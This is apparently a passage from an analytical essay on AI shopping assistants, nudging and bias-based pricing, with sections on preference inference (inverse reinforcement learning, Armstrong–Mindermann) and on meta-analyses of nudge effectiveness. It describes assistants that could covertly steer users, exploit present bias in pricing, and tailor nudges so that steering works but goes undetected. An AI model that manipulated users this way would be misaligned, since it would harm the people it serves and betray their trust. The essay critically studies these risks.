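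They object to nudging people into buying things, at least when it works against the buyer, but not to openly selling a nudge, such as a fitness tracker that prods its owner to exercise. They distinguish "Pareto" nudges, which benefit both the seller and the customer, from exploitative ones, which benefit the seller at the customer's expense. How a nudge is classified depends on what the outcome is compared with. The instalment plan left the user slightly better off than the cheap refrigerator would have, so a lender could call it a Pareto nudge, even though paying in cash would have been much better for the user. An assistant that could have explained the cash price has little excuse for comparing the plan with the cheap refrigerator instead.

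Ivanković and Engelen also worry about "nudge stacking". Each billboard or search result may be easy to resist, but resisting hundreds takes attention, and people who are short of money often have less attention to spare. They admit that nobody has yet measured how nudges combine, and that some may cancel each other out.

### Charging people for their biases

Sunstein wants choice engines to correct people's biases, but he has also written about sellers who profit from those biases. In *Algorithmic Harm*, he and Bar-Gill argue that algorithms will mostly help consumers who are well informed and unbiased. They expect serious harm to people who lack information or have strong biases, such as unrealistic optimism or a focus on the short term.

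Critics' clearest example is pricing. In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), Bar-Gill says that charging people different prices isn't necessarily bad, but that it does much more harm when someone pays more only because they have "a greater cognitive bias than you do".

The refrigerator loan shows how this could work. A patient user, with a β of 1, will borrow only if the loan costs less than paying the $300 now, so they will pay at most about $39 a year for ten years. The user with a β of 0.6 won't pay the $300 now. But the loan payments and the electricity savings both lie in the future, so β shrinks them equally, and this user will accept any payment below the $60 a year they save. A lender with a good bias model can therefore charge the patient user $39 a year and the biased one $59. The biased user pays about $152 more in today's money for the same loan,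 and keeps about $8 of the $157 that the efficient refrigerator was worth to them.

Nobody in this example lies, and the biased user is still slightly better off than with the cheap refrigerator. The patient user may get a better offer than from a lender that charges everyone the same price. *Algorithmic Harm: A Response to Critics* (Sunstein and Bar-Gill, 2026) therefore considers the harms of forbidding personalisation as well as of allowing it. But the same estimate of β that would let an assistant help the biased user lets a lender take nearly all the benefit, so it matters a great deal who can use the estimate.

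### One steer and a hundred million users

Yeung points out that a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, whereas a change by Facebook can affect millions of people at once. Suppose an assistant has 100 million users who are each about to buy an appliance, and a small change in its wording moves 1 percent of them to a different model. That changes a million purchases. If each of those users ends up $30 worse off, they lose $30 million between them. (ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.)

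No user could detect this. Suppose half of all users would choose a certain brand without the steer and 51 percent choose it with the steer. Ninety-nine in a hundred buy what they would have bought anyway, and the hundredth sees only one sensible-looking list. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference takes about 39,000 purchases with the steer and as many without it. A user who bought an appliance every day would need more than a century to collect the first half of this evidence, while the company could collect all of it within hours.

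Outsiders can do better by pooling many people's experience. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined on a large scale who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost tiers. Researchers can count ads because they carry labels, but it is much harder to count sentences that an assistant has phrased a little differently for each person, particularly when nobody knows what it would have written otherwise.

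Scale also changes what happens when an assistant makes honest mistakes. A million salespeople who misjudge their customers will make different mistakes, and many of these cancel out across the market. If each adviser's error has a standard deviation of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average error of n advisers has a variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If a million advisers make independent errors, their average error is typically a thousandth of σ, the typical error of a single adviser. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is only 0.1, the average error is typically nearly a third of σ, and adding more advisers hardly reduces it. When one model advises everybody, its errors about similar users will be highly correlated. If it wrongly takes people who mention money worries to be present-biased, it will push all of them towards higher upfront costs, including those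 who really are short of cash.

Central control has an advantage because the company can correct a mistake for everyone at once, which nobody could do with a million salespeople. But the company first has to notice the mistake and want to correct it, and it may take a long time to correct one that raises sales.

### Who pays the assistant

The largest assistants now earn money in ways that give their owners different reasons to steer.

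ChatGPT's ads reached $1 billion in annualised revenue less than 200 days after their launch, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and by late October more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. Since April, advertisers have been able to pay per click. In *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale*, Battelle (2026) predicts that if these ads do worse than Google's or Meta's, OpenAI will have to change its products until the ads do better.

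So far OpenAI has kept ads and answers apart. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a separate system in which a language model reads the conversation and nominates ads that might fit. This protects the answer but doesn't prevent steering. When a user writes "I can't face another big bill this month", the ad system receives as much information about them as the assistant does. OpenAI says that if personalisation and memory are on, ChatGPT may also use memories and recent chats to select an ad. An honest comparison of two refrigerators could then appear above an offer of "nothing to pay today". A system that favours whatever people click on could come to exploit present bias without anyone at OpenAI deciding that it should.

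Meta's Muse, a personal agent launched in September 2026, can also complete the purchase. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on the company's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set one up. Shopping is the most common use, and the average purchase is over $200. Meta plans to keep Muse free for most people and charge businesses a fee on the transactions it helps with.

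A fee like that rewards Meta when people buy. If a user asks whether their old refrigerator will last another year, Meta earns nothing when Muse advises keeping it. If the fee is a percentage, Meta earns more from more expensive refrigerators, and if some sellers pay higher rates than others, Meta gains when Muse sends people to those sellers. None of this shows that Muse gives bad advice. Estate agents also earn nothing unless the house sells, and some are honest, but people know how they make their money and allow for it. Meta also plans a version of Muse whose contents even Meta can't see, which would be good for privacy but might make it harder for anyone to check for a pattern in its advice.

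OpenAI earns money differently from its own shopping agents, called Dots, which it sells by subscription. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that in December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month, after first limiting them to a $100 plan. Dots can browse, send emails and buy things through accounts the user connects. A subscription gives OpenAI a reason to keep the user satisfied, and OpenAI earns the same from that user whether or not they buy a refrigerator. It may still have a reason to make people dependent, since someone who can no longer shop without a Dot is unlikely to cancel.

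People who can spare $20 a month can therefore pay for their own assistant, while others use one that advertisers or shops pay for. If Ivanković and Engelen are right that people short of money find nudges harder to resist, the assistants with the stronger commercial incentives to steer will serve the users least able to resist.

### Competition and protection

Defenders of markets would expect competition to solve much of this. Robert Sugden argues that businesses prosper by offering customers something they want, and a user who dislikes Muse can switch to Dots or to a similar agent from the startup Instinct. Schmidt doubts that leaving gives customers much control. A customer who leaves doesn't tell the company which nudge drove them away, and the company may react to falling sales by steering harder. Customers also can't punish nudges they haven't noticed, and the market rewards nudges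 that work because they raise sales. Ivanković and Engelen add that people tend to think advertising doesn't affect them, and that they talk themselves into liking what they bought.

Competition probably does keep assistants reliable on things users can check afterwards, such as whether the same television was cheaper elsewhere. It will do little about steering that changes one purchase in a hundred. Switching also has a drawback, because a new assistant hasn't had months to learn about the user.

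A user could instead ask a second assistant to check the first. If each misses 20 percent of bad deals and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same bad deal 4 percent of the time. If they make the same mistakes, both will miss it 20 percent of the time. Independence is doubtful, because several models behaved very similarly in the game with baskets of prizes. The check is more useful if the second assistant runs on a different model and its provider makes money in a different way.

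The best reply is that assistants can protect people from everyone else's nudges. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a recently bought television selling for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. Most people would never do this themselves, and shops profit from their inertia. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects that agents will eventually stop browsing websites the way people do. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let people's agents deal directly with businesses' agents. Shoppers would then not see a banner that says "nothing to pay today", so it could not tempt them.

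This would be a real gain for shoppers, but as Osmonbekov notes, it would also give Meta more influence over which sellers they find and where they spend their money. Schmidt wanted public bodies to contain private nudgers because citizens can control public bodies. An assistant that contains private nudgers takes on much of the same power, but citizens don't control it. It would be more like the partner with the candy key if users could read its notes on their biases, tell it which temptations to guard against, and dismiss it without losing their history. Users would also need someone independent to compare its answers across many thousands of people, because they can't do that themselves.

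## Can an assistant tell a bias from a preference?

A user who read the assistant's notes on them might accept every fact and still object to the word "bias". They could say they turned down the efficient refrigerator because they would rather have the $300. To call that a mistake, the assistant needs a standard to judge the choice by. O'Donoghue and Rabin's standard sets β to 1, and Thaler and Sunstein's is what people would choose if they paid full attention and had complete information and self-control.

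Some mistakes are obvious without any such theory. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) mentions Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. She wanted wine but not poison, so one true belief would have corrected her mistake. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the example of households that pay more than they need to for identical energy because the tariffs are complicated. An assistant can correct mistakes like these by supplying a fact. The refrigerator user, though, may know all the figures and still refuse.

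### Preferences with the mistakes taken out

The usual method for harder cases is preference purification. When someone's choices are inconsistent, economists treat the inconsistency as a mistake, work out what the person would have preferred without it, and judge policies by how well they satisfy the corrected preference. One version is for doctors treating an unconscious patient who once answered survey questions about risky treatments. A statistician uses the answers to estimate how far the patient distorts probabilities and overweights losses, and the doctor corrects for both and chooses a treatment based on the preferences that remain. An assistant uses the same method when it estimates a user's β at 0.6, resets it to 1 and recommends the efficient refrigerator.

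Infante and colleagues doubt that people always have an underlying preference to recover. In one experiment they describe, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as much, so something seems to have gone wrong, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

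Critics of preference purification argue that it pictures a person as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. The inner agent has complete and consistent preferences, but the shell distorts them before they show up in the person's choices. Psychologists can explain much about the shell, but nobody has explained how the inner agent would get its preferences.

To show the difficulty, they imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the cafeteria counter. They then give Joe the intelligence of Einstein, the self-control of Gandhi and a perfect memory, and call him SuperReasoner. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. If those facts don't settle whether health or enjoyment matters more, he has no reason to resist a slight inclination towards whatever is in front. So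 he may be as easy to steer as Joe, and the cafeteria director can't find out what Joe "really" wants by asking what SuperReasoner would do.

This objection is convincing about cake, but it doesn't make every choice arbitrary. If the efficient refrigerator cost only $10 more and still saved $60 a year, hardly any way of weighing the present against the future would justify refusing it. The objection applies where more than one answer is reasonable. That is a problem for Sunstein, because people also differ most on those choices, and he wanted a personal assistant because people differ.

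### Mary and the mousse

Hausman tells a story about a friend, Mary, who is borderline diabetic. At a dinner party on Tuesday, she ate two portions of chocolate mousse, knowing what was in it and what it could do to her. On Wednesday morning, she felt sluggish and wished she had more self-control.

Mary now disowns the preference she acted on, but a preference can change without having been mistaken. Hausman, for example, wants toast on some mornings and cereal on others. Mary might answer that abstaining expresses her real values and indulging doesn't, but she could be wrong. Hausman suggests she may be "a repressed epicure" who has not yet overcome an ascetic upbringing.

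Hausman used to defend purification. When Infante and colleagues criticised it, he replied with a similar case, a woman who goes on sugar binges and regrets them. He argued that her regret and her general concern for her health show what she would prefer if she were rational, and that we can see this without believing in an inner agent. According to Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied in *‘On the Econ within’* that the example makes sense only if there is an inner agent.

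By 2022 Hausman had come to agree with them. He now says that people often form their preferences at the moment of choosing, so purifying those preferences means inventing a ranking that didn't exist. An employee enrolled in a pension by default and one left out by default may end up equally content. If so, asking each of them whether they are better off won't show which default was better.

Beck tries to rescue purification by redefining a person's purified preferences as the ones they would have if they met the consistency requirements they themselves accept. This answers the complaint about psychology, because it doesn't assume that the person had those preferences all along. But there is usually more than one way to make preferences consistent. The refrigerator user, who refuses to buy today but plans to buy next year, could become consistent by buying today or by dropping the plan.

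### Inferring what people want from what they do

Computer scientists have run into the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which aims to build systems that learn what people want from their behavior. The simplest methods assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes. If someone smokes every day but wishes they didn't, these methods would treat smoking as what they want.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a method for inferring preferences that allows for temptation. Its input is the route someone takes across a small map with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. It assumes that people may discount the future hyperbolically, which means they give disproportionate weight to immediate pleasures. One walker sets off for the café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. A walker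 who only wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer branch. A second walker takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop, which makes little sense unless the walker expects to give in to temptation on the shorter one.

In a set of three walks, the walker eats donuts twice and reaches the café once, by the long route. A method that ignores temptation infers a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café. When they asked 50 people the same question, 27 (54 percent) said the café. This shows only that the people were divided, and the model's probability was also close to even.

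An assistant could learn more about a user's biases from one request to hide all instalment offers than from a hundred ordinary purchases, because people rarely avoid a temptation they don't feel. But only people who foresee their own weakness take such precautions, so the assistant gets no such evidence from naïve users, who don't foresee it and need the most help.

The researchers also specified in advance which bias the model should look for. The model then inferred whether the walker had that bias, how strong it was and whether the walker foresaw it, along with the walker's preferences and beliefs. When Evans and colleagues gave people no background about the walker, the most common explanations were that the walker didn't know the nearer donut shop was open or liked the other branch better, neither of which involves temptation.

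### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

A more ambitious assistant might assume nothing about a person's biases and try to learn both the biases and the preferences from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this can't work, even if the assistant knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

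One formal model describes a person with three objects. The policy, π, is what the person does in each situation. The reward function, R, gives a number for how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner, p, is everything that turns wants into actions, including the person's biases. An explanation of the person is a pair (p, R), and it fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

Behaviour alone puts no limit on the reward function R. Any R fits the observed policy π perfectly when paired with a planner p that ignores its input and always produces π.

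The natural reply is that this explanation is silly and that the assistant should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They then show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits. Running its planner on its reward function gives π, so a program for the pair becomes a program for π with a few extra lines.
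2. A few more lines turn π into an absurd pair. One absurd pair has a person who wants nothing and does π anyway. Another has a person who is perfectly rational and wants, at every moment, exactly what they do. A third has a person who wants the opposite of everything they do and always chooses worst.
3. So K(absurd pair) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c, where c is the length of the extra lines.

Reversing signs also produces a competing explanation. Let −R be the reward function with every want reversed, and let −p be the planner that reverses whatever it receives before using it. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. If a sensible explanation is that the user likes money and is somewhat present-biased, the reversed one is that the user hates money and systematically fails to get rid of it. The two explanations make identical predictions and are almost equally simple.

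The proof depends on using a reasonable programming language, in which c is small. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that sensible explanations are much more complex than the absurd ones, because they have to include how strong each bias is in each situation. Anchoring, for instance, seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The trick with signs works whether or not they are right about this.

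They compare the result to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. To infer wants from behaviour, an assistant needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people value or what counts as rational. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and largely share them.

In practice, developers can easily rule out absurd explanations, such as that users hate money. It is harder to choose between explanations that are all sensible. The theorem matters more for showing that, even in principle, an assistant can't get its standard of error from the data. Someone chose that standard, and users can ask who chose it and why.

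### What researchers have shown since

Several papers since 2024 have examined what an assistant can learn once it does assume something about people. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied people who don't discount the future at a steady rate. They proved that in nearly any fixed set of choices, two people can want different things and behave identically, even though their best actions would differ under steady discounting. More observations of the same choices don't help. In the refrigerator case, the assistant therefore can't watch a present-biased user, remove the bias from its model and be sure that the remaining preferences are correct. However, it knows the prices and can see the user make other kinds of choice, which gives it more information than the proof assumes.

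*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews a similar finding from economics, that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine how patient people are, what they want and what they believe all at once. Knowing one of these makes the others easier to infer. Researchers can work out what a tennis server believes about an opponent because they can safely assume the server wants to win, but the goal of a purchase is rarely that clear.

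Mistakes that people grow out of are easier to distinguish from preferences, but only up to a point. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone whose choices improve with practice until, on average, they are as good as possible. An observer can eventually learn which option this person likes best, but in general can learn nothing about how they rank the rest. Learning that ranking requires a further assumption, such as that people make worse mistakes less often. The usual version of this assumption treats people as knowing more than they do.

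Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied a bias that doesn't fade. Suppose a diner enjoys 80 percent of the meals at a restaurant but registers only half of the good ones. This diner will order exactly as an accurate diner would if only 40 percent of the meals were good. If the same thing happens with every restaurant, an assistant that sees only the orders can't tell the two diners apart. Biechy and colleagues proved this for a simple model of learning and then simulated it. After as many as 800 choices, their best classifiers identified the biased users 50 percent of the time, no better than chance.

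An observer could better tell a bias from a preference by interfering with outcomes. If the observer secretly makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives up on it, whereas a user with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row separated the two almost completely. The method doesn't work on the diner who overlooks good meals, and users would abandon an assistant that recommended 16 bad restaurants as a test. Biechy and colleagues say that developers should never fabricate outcomes.

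An assistant that steers a user's choices also makes those choices less reliable as evidence of what the user prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a system may show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from their purchases that they love the product. If the assistant silently puts the efficient refrigerator first and the user buys it, the purchase looks like proof that the user wanted it.

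Asking the user is a more polite way to interfere. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) points out that if two possible users would leave the same records but want different things, any method that relies on the records will be wrong about one of them at least half the time. A reliable statement from the user can tell the two apart.

### The same refusal from a different user

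The present-biased user, with a β of 0.6 and a δ of 0.95, refused the efficient refrigerator because the savings felt like $274. Now take a user with no present bias at all, who is simply less patient. For this user β is 1 and δ is 0.86, and the savings are worth

60 × (0.86 + 0.86² + … + 0.86¹⁰) ≈ 60 × 4.78 ≈ $287

which is also less than $300. This user refuses too, and by O'Donoghue and Rabin's standard the refusal is no mistake. Nor is it eccentric. Spending $300 to save $60 a year for ten years is like an investment that returns about 15 percent a year, so anyone who is paying 20 percent interest on a credit card would do better to pay off the card.

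To tell the two users apart, the assistant can ask each of them now about buying the refrigerator a year from now. With both the price and the savings in the future, β can't change the answer:

- for the present-biased user, 0.6 × 0.95 × (457 − 300) ≈ +$90, so they agree to buy;
- for the impatient user, 0.86 × (287 − 300) ≈ −$11, so they still refuse.

One question thus does what a long record of refusals couldn't. But other users can give the same pairs of answers for other reasons:

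| User | Asked to buy today | Asked now about buying in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Present-biased (β = 0.6, δ = 0.95) | Refuses, because the savings feel like $274 | Agrees |
| Steadily impatient (β = 1, δ = 0.86) | Refuses, because the savings are worth $287 | Refuses |
| Patient (β = 1, δ = 0.95), but keeps refrigerators for only five years | Refuses, because the savings are worth $258 | Refuses |
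| Patient (β = 1, δ = 0.95), but short of cash this month | Refuses, because the $300 has a more urgent use | Agrees |

The user who is short of cash gives the same two answers as the one with a present bias. An assistant that relied on those answers alone would diagnose a bias in someone who was sensibly managing a tight month. Before estimating anything, it should ask, as Koralus's tutor would, where the $300 would come from and how long the user expects to keep the machine.

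Saying yes to next year's purchase also commits people to nothing, so they may agree because it sounds prudent. A better test would let them order now for delivery and payment next year, with a small fee for cancelling. Even that test would miss naïve users, who see no reason to commit themselves in advance.

### Which judgement should count

Suppose the assistant has asked everything and is right that this user's β is 0.6. The user sincerely judges that the efficient refrigerator would be worth buying next year but isn't worth buying today. The test shows that these judgements conflict but can't show which one is mistaken.

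Skalse and Abate give an example of such a conflict. Joining a gym takes 1 unit of effort, exercising takes 16, and the benefit is 30. Each comes one step after the last. A person gives full weight to what happens now, half to what happens one step later and a third to what happens two steps later. From home, joining and exercising comes to −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1, so the person joins. At the gym, exercising comes to −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. Skalse and Abate conclude that there is no longer one clear sense in which one plan is better than another. A resolute person would join and exercise, a naïve one would join and go home, and a sophisticated one would not join.

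O'Donoghue and Rabin favour the judgement made in advance. A defender can say that the user holds this judgement all year and abandons it only on the day of payment, when one cost is unusually vivid. But that is also the only day the user has to bear that cost, and people who plan far ahead can underestimate how hard the plan will be to follow. A dieter who resolves in January never to eat dessert again isn't obviously wiser than the same person choosing to eat cake at a wedding.

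Passing influences can also affect judgements made in advance. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers chose a snack that would arrive a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one when choosing in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than just after lunch, even though the snack would arrive at the same time. Similarly, a user might answer a question about buying a refrigerator next year differently on payday than on the day before the rent is due.

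A judgement made in advance probably deserves extra weight when the user also expresses it afterwards. Someone who plans to buy efficient appliances, balks every time and complains about the electricity bill every winter favours efficient appliances both before and after each choice. This is a reason to remind them of the plan, but it doesn't prove that each refusal was a mistake.

### What standard an assistant could use

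Hausman's solution is to give up on true preferences and rely on rules of thumb about what is good for people. Fruit is healthier than mousse, it is good to be healthy, and mousse has no other generally important benefit. He thinks this is enough to justify putting the fruit in front, since anyone who wants the mousse can easily take it.

This works for a cafeteria, but it removes most of the reason for having a personal assistant. In an earlier essay, *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, Hausman (2018) says that such rules are "not well suited to judge what is good for a particular individual". His example is Mortimer, who has just lost his job and may really need the chocolate cake today. A rule such as "people who keep a refrigerator for ten years usually gain from an efficient one" would justify recommending the same refrigerator to nearly everybody. The assistant could tailor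 the figures to the user's electricity price, but it couldn't say that this user was wrong to refuse. It could try narrower rules, about people with the user's income and debts, but there is less evidence about narrower groups.

Another solution is to count something as a mistake only if the user would agree on reflection that it was one. Hausman quotes such a test from the social scientists Julian Le Grand and Bill New. The person would have to admit that the error was real and not trivial, that they would probably repeat it, and that they should have known better. This preserves more of Sunstein's case, because the assistant can use a bias model to guess which mistakes a user might admit to. But it can check the guess only by showing the user the reasoning, so if it orders options silently, it can't find out whether there was a mistake to correct.

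People's reflections can also depend on who guides them. The statistician Leonard Savage once chose between imaginary gambles in a way that broke the axioms of his own theory. He redescribed the gambles as numbered lottery tickets, saw that his choices conflicted, and changed one of them. Someone less attached to the theory might have kept the choices and dropped an axiom. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study of the same puzzle in which people disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued with them. A persuasive assistant could probably get many users to agree that they had been present-biased, including some who had only been short of cash.

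Sugden rejects both solutions because both still judge people's choices by how good the results are for them. *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, a review by Jason Collins, describes Sugden's book as an attempt to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which looks for arrangements that each person could agree to. Sugden's standard is opportunity, by which he means that it is good for people to be able to get what they want, when they want it and at a price they are willing to pay, even if their wants are inconsistent over time. On this view, a user who refuses today and would buy next year has made no error and should be able to do both.

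An assistant that followed Sugden would have no reason to use a bias model to correct users' choices. It could still give very personal help by searching for options the user didn't know about, comparing prices and explaining terms. Opportunity is an attractive standard for a seller or a search engine, but it gives an adviser too little basis for advice. The instalment plan adds an option, so it is hard to object to on this ground alone, even at $59 a year, though Sugden could complain that the lender never offered this user the $39 plan. The standard also fits poorly with users who want to limit their own future choices, because a binding commitment deliberately gives up a later opportunity.

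The remaining option is to ask the user. The assistant can tell them that they planned in January to buy the efficient model and now seem inclined not to, and ask which judgement they want to follow. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because what people say is also behaviour, and someone has to assume that it carries authority. But it is a very mild assumption that an adult's informed answer about their own refrigerator should normally settle the matter. Asking also lets the user, not the developer, choose between the two judgements.

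Asking the user seems the best of the four options for an assistant. It still allows some personalisation, though less than Sunstein hoped for. The assistant uses its bias model to choose which questions are worth the user's time, and the user decides whether there is a bias. If a user has delegated the choice and doesn't want questions, Hausman's rules of thumb are a reasonable fallback, provided the assistant doesn't present them as knowledge of what this user really wants.

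### What evidence would help

Part of the dispute is about facts. Purification is plausible only for choices on which people's judgements stay the same when the wording, the time of day and the order of the options change. Researchers could identify these choices by asking the same people about the same purchase several times over a year, in different ways, while recording their cash and debts.

The researchers could then let an assistant steer a randomly chosen half of these people towards the efficient refrigerator, and ask everyone a year later which model they would choose if they were starting again. If people had a hidden preference for efficiency, most of those who bought the cheap model should wish they hadn't, and few of the others should. If they formed their preference on the spot, both groups should be about equally happy with what they have. One complication is that people grow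 attached to whatever they own, as with the coffee mugs, so the researchers should also ask about something nobody in the study has bought yet, such as a boiler with a high price and low running costs.

A simpler experiment would test the assistant on the purchase histories and conversations of people whose circumstances the researchers already know, some of them present-biased, some impatient and some merely short of money. The researchers would count how often it finds a bias in people who have none, then check whether letting it ask two questions first makes this error less common.

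## Does personal tailoring make steering hard to resist?

An assistant could estimate a user's biases correctly and still fail to change what the user buys. Defenders of nudging find this reassuring. Thaler and Sunstein require a nudge to be avoidable with little effort or expense, and the philosopher Yashar Saghai requires it to be "easily resistible". Schmidt and Engelen note that most people ignore a typical nudge. They also see a tension, because a nudge has to work to be worth defending, but if it works too well, people may wonder whether anyone can resist it. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) takes up this tension.

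### Small effects and easy resistance

A nudge is easy to resist if people who don't want the option it favours can readily act against it. Such a nudge can still have a large effect. Suppose an assistant lists the efficient refrigerator first for 100 users, 50 of whom would want it on reflection. If the new order leads 30 of those 50 to buy it and affects no one else, the effect is large and the nudge is easy to resist. If it instead leads 15 of those 50 and 15 of the other users to buy it, the effect is just as large, but 15 people have failed to resist the nudge.

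Real nudges seem to be more like the harmless case. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes research in which people's susceptibility to a nudge depended on whether they already wanted the option it favoured, not on whether they were deciding automatically or deliberately. The two-system account of why nudges work doesn't easily explain this result. Automatic enrolment greatly increases membership of pension plans, but it could therefore still be easy to resist if most of the extra members had already been meaning to join.

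That is reassuring about a nudge that treats everybody alike, but less so about an assistant that can look for the exceptions, the users on whom a particular nudge works even though they don't want the result.

### How much ordinary nudges do

In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 440 measured effects of nudges from over 200 publications. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, equivalent to about six and a half points on an IQ scale. That is a large effect for a change as inexpensive as moving the salad in a cafeteria.

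Critics soon replied that journals prefer to publish successes. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected the average for this bias and got 0.04 standard deviations, which on an IQ scale is about half a point. Their data fitted a small average effect and no average effect about equally well, and neither would mean that nudges never work. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the average rose to 0.11. For nudges that change the information people see, the evidence favoured an average of zero by about 34 to 1. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, the estimate was 0.12 and the evidence was inconclusive. An assistant that only talks is mostly limited to changing the information people see, but one that places orders for the user can also set defaults.

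In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided the problem of unpublished failures by obtaining all 126 trials that two large American government nudge units had run. The trials covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the nudger wanted by 8.7 percentage points in academic journals, but by only 1.4 points in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, which small trials made worse. Dung reports that a typical academic trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. If a nudge's true effect is 2 points, a trial like that will usually reach statistical significance only when chance has exaggerated the result, and journals tend to publish significant results.

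Some popular techniques, such as telling a user that most people in their street have bought the efficient model, may do even less. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* pooled 89 studies of health messages that work this way, and the small average effect disappeared after correction for publication bias.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) questions the corrected averages. The method behind the figure of 0.04 also implies that effects vary widely between nudges, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If the effects followed a bell curve with that average and spread, about 30 percent of nudges would have a true effect above 0.2, and about 45 percent would push people the wrong way. Yet only 9 percent of the published estimates are negative. Researchers may have left many backfiring nudges unpublished. Or it may be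 that few nudges backfire, most do very little and some do a lot, in which case the bell curve was the wrong assumption and the true average is well above zero. Replication Index argues that the published data can't settle which explanation is right.

Tailoring helps only if different people respond to different nudges, and this variation doesn't yet show that they do. Some nudges may work better than others on everybody, as defaults seem to, and an assistant could then use the best one on all its users without knowing anything about them.

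A weak nudge is also probably not harmless. Dung argues that when a nudge is less effective, its benefits shrink in proportion, but the moral objections to it often remain just as strong. A hidden nudge is still hidden if it fails, and an official who tries to impose the government's values on people has done something objectionable even if nobody changes their behaviour. The same is true of an assistant that chooses its wording to suit a user's present bias but doesn't make the sale.

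Dung's argument, applied in the other direction, would oddly favor tailoring. If objections to a nudge don't grow in proportion to its effectiveness either, then tailoring that makes a helpful nudge three times as effective triples the good it does but less than triples the wrong. This reasoning covers only nudges that serve the user's interests, which are the ones Dung discusses, and it assumes that people can resist the stronger nudge as easily as the weaker one.

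### Why matching could matter

Tailoring could turn a set of weak nudges into a strong one. Suppose an assistant's users fall into five equal groups, each responding to only one kind of nudge: monthly figures, warnings about losses, defaults, deadlines or what the neighbours bought. The right nudge moves a person half the time, and the other four have no effect. Sending everyone the same nudge would then move 10% of users, while giving each person the right one would move 50%.

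If the assistant uses the same nudge on everyone, it affects one group in five and moves 10 percent of users. If it always matches the nudge to the person, it moves 50 percent. If it matches correctly 60 percent of the time, it moves 0.6 × 50, or 30 percent. So even a fairly poor bias model would triple the effect of using one nudge for everyone. An assistant that matched at random would be right 20 percent of the time and would move only 10 percent.

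These results depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | One nudge for all | Matching right 60% of the time | Perfect matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrongly matched nudge does nothing | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| A wrongly matched nudge puts off 10% of the people who get it, but a general one puts off nobody | 10% | 26% | 50% |
| One general nudge moves 40% of every group | 40% | 30% | 50% |

In the last row, the general nudge works better than one tailored with a bias model unless the assistant matches nudges to users correctly more than 80 percent of the time. The value of tailoring therefore depends on how much people differ in what influences them and how accurately the assistant can identify those differences.

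In this example, tailoring means that each user gets the one nudge in five that can work on them. The nudges themselves are no stronger, and each still fails half the time on the people it suits. The fact that most people ignore a typical nudge was reassuring because any given user would probably ignore it too. That reassurance no longer holds when an assistant matches nudges to users well, even though nothing it does would look forceful to an observer.

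### An adversary trained on human choices

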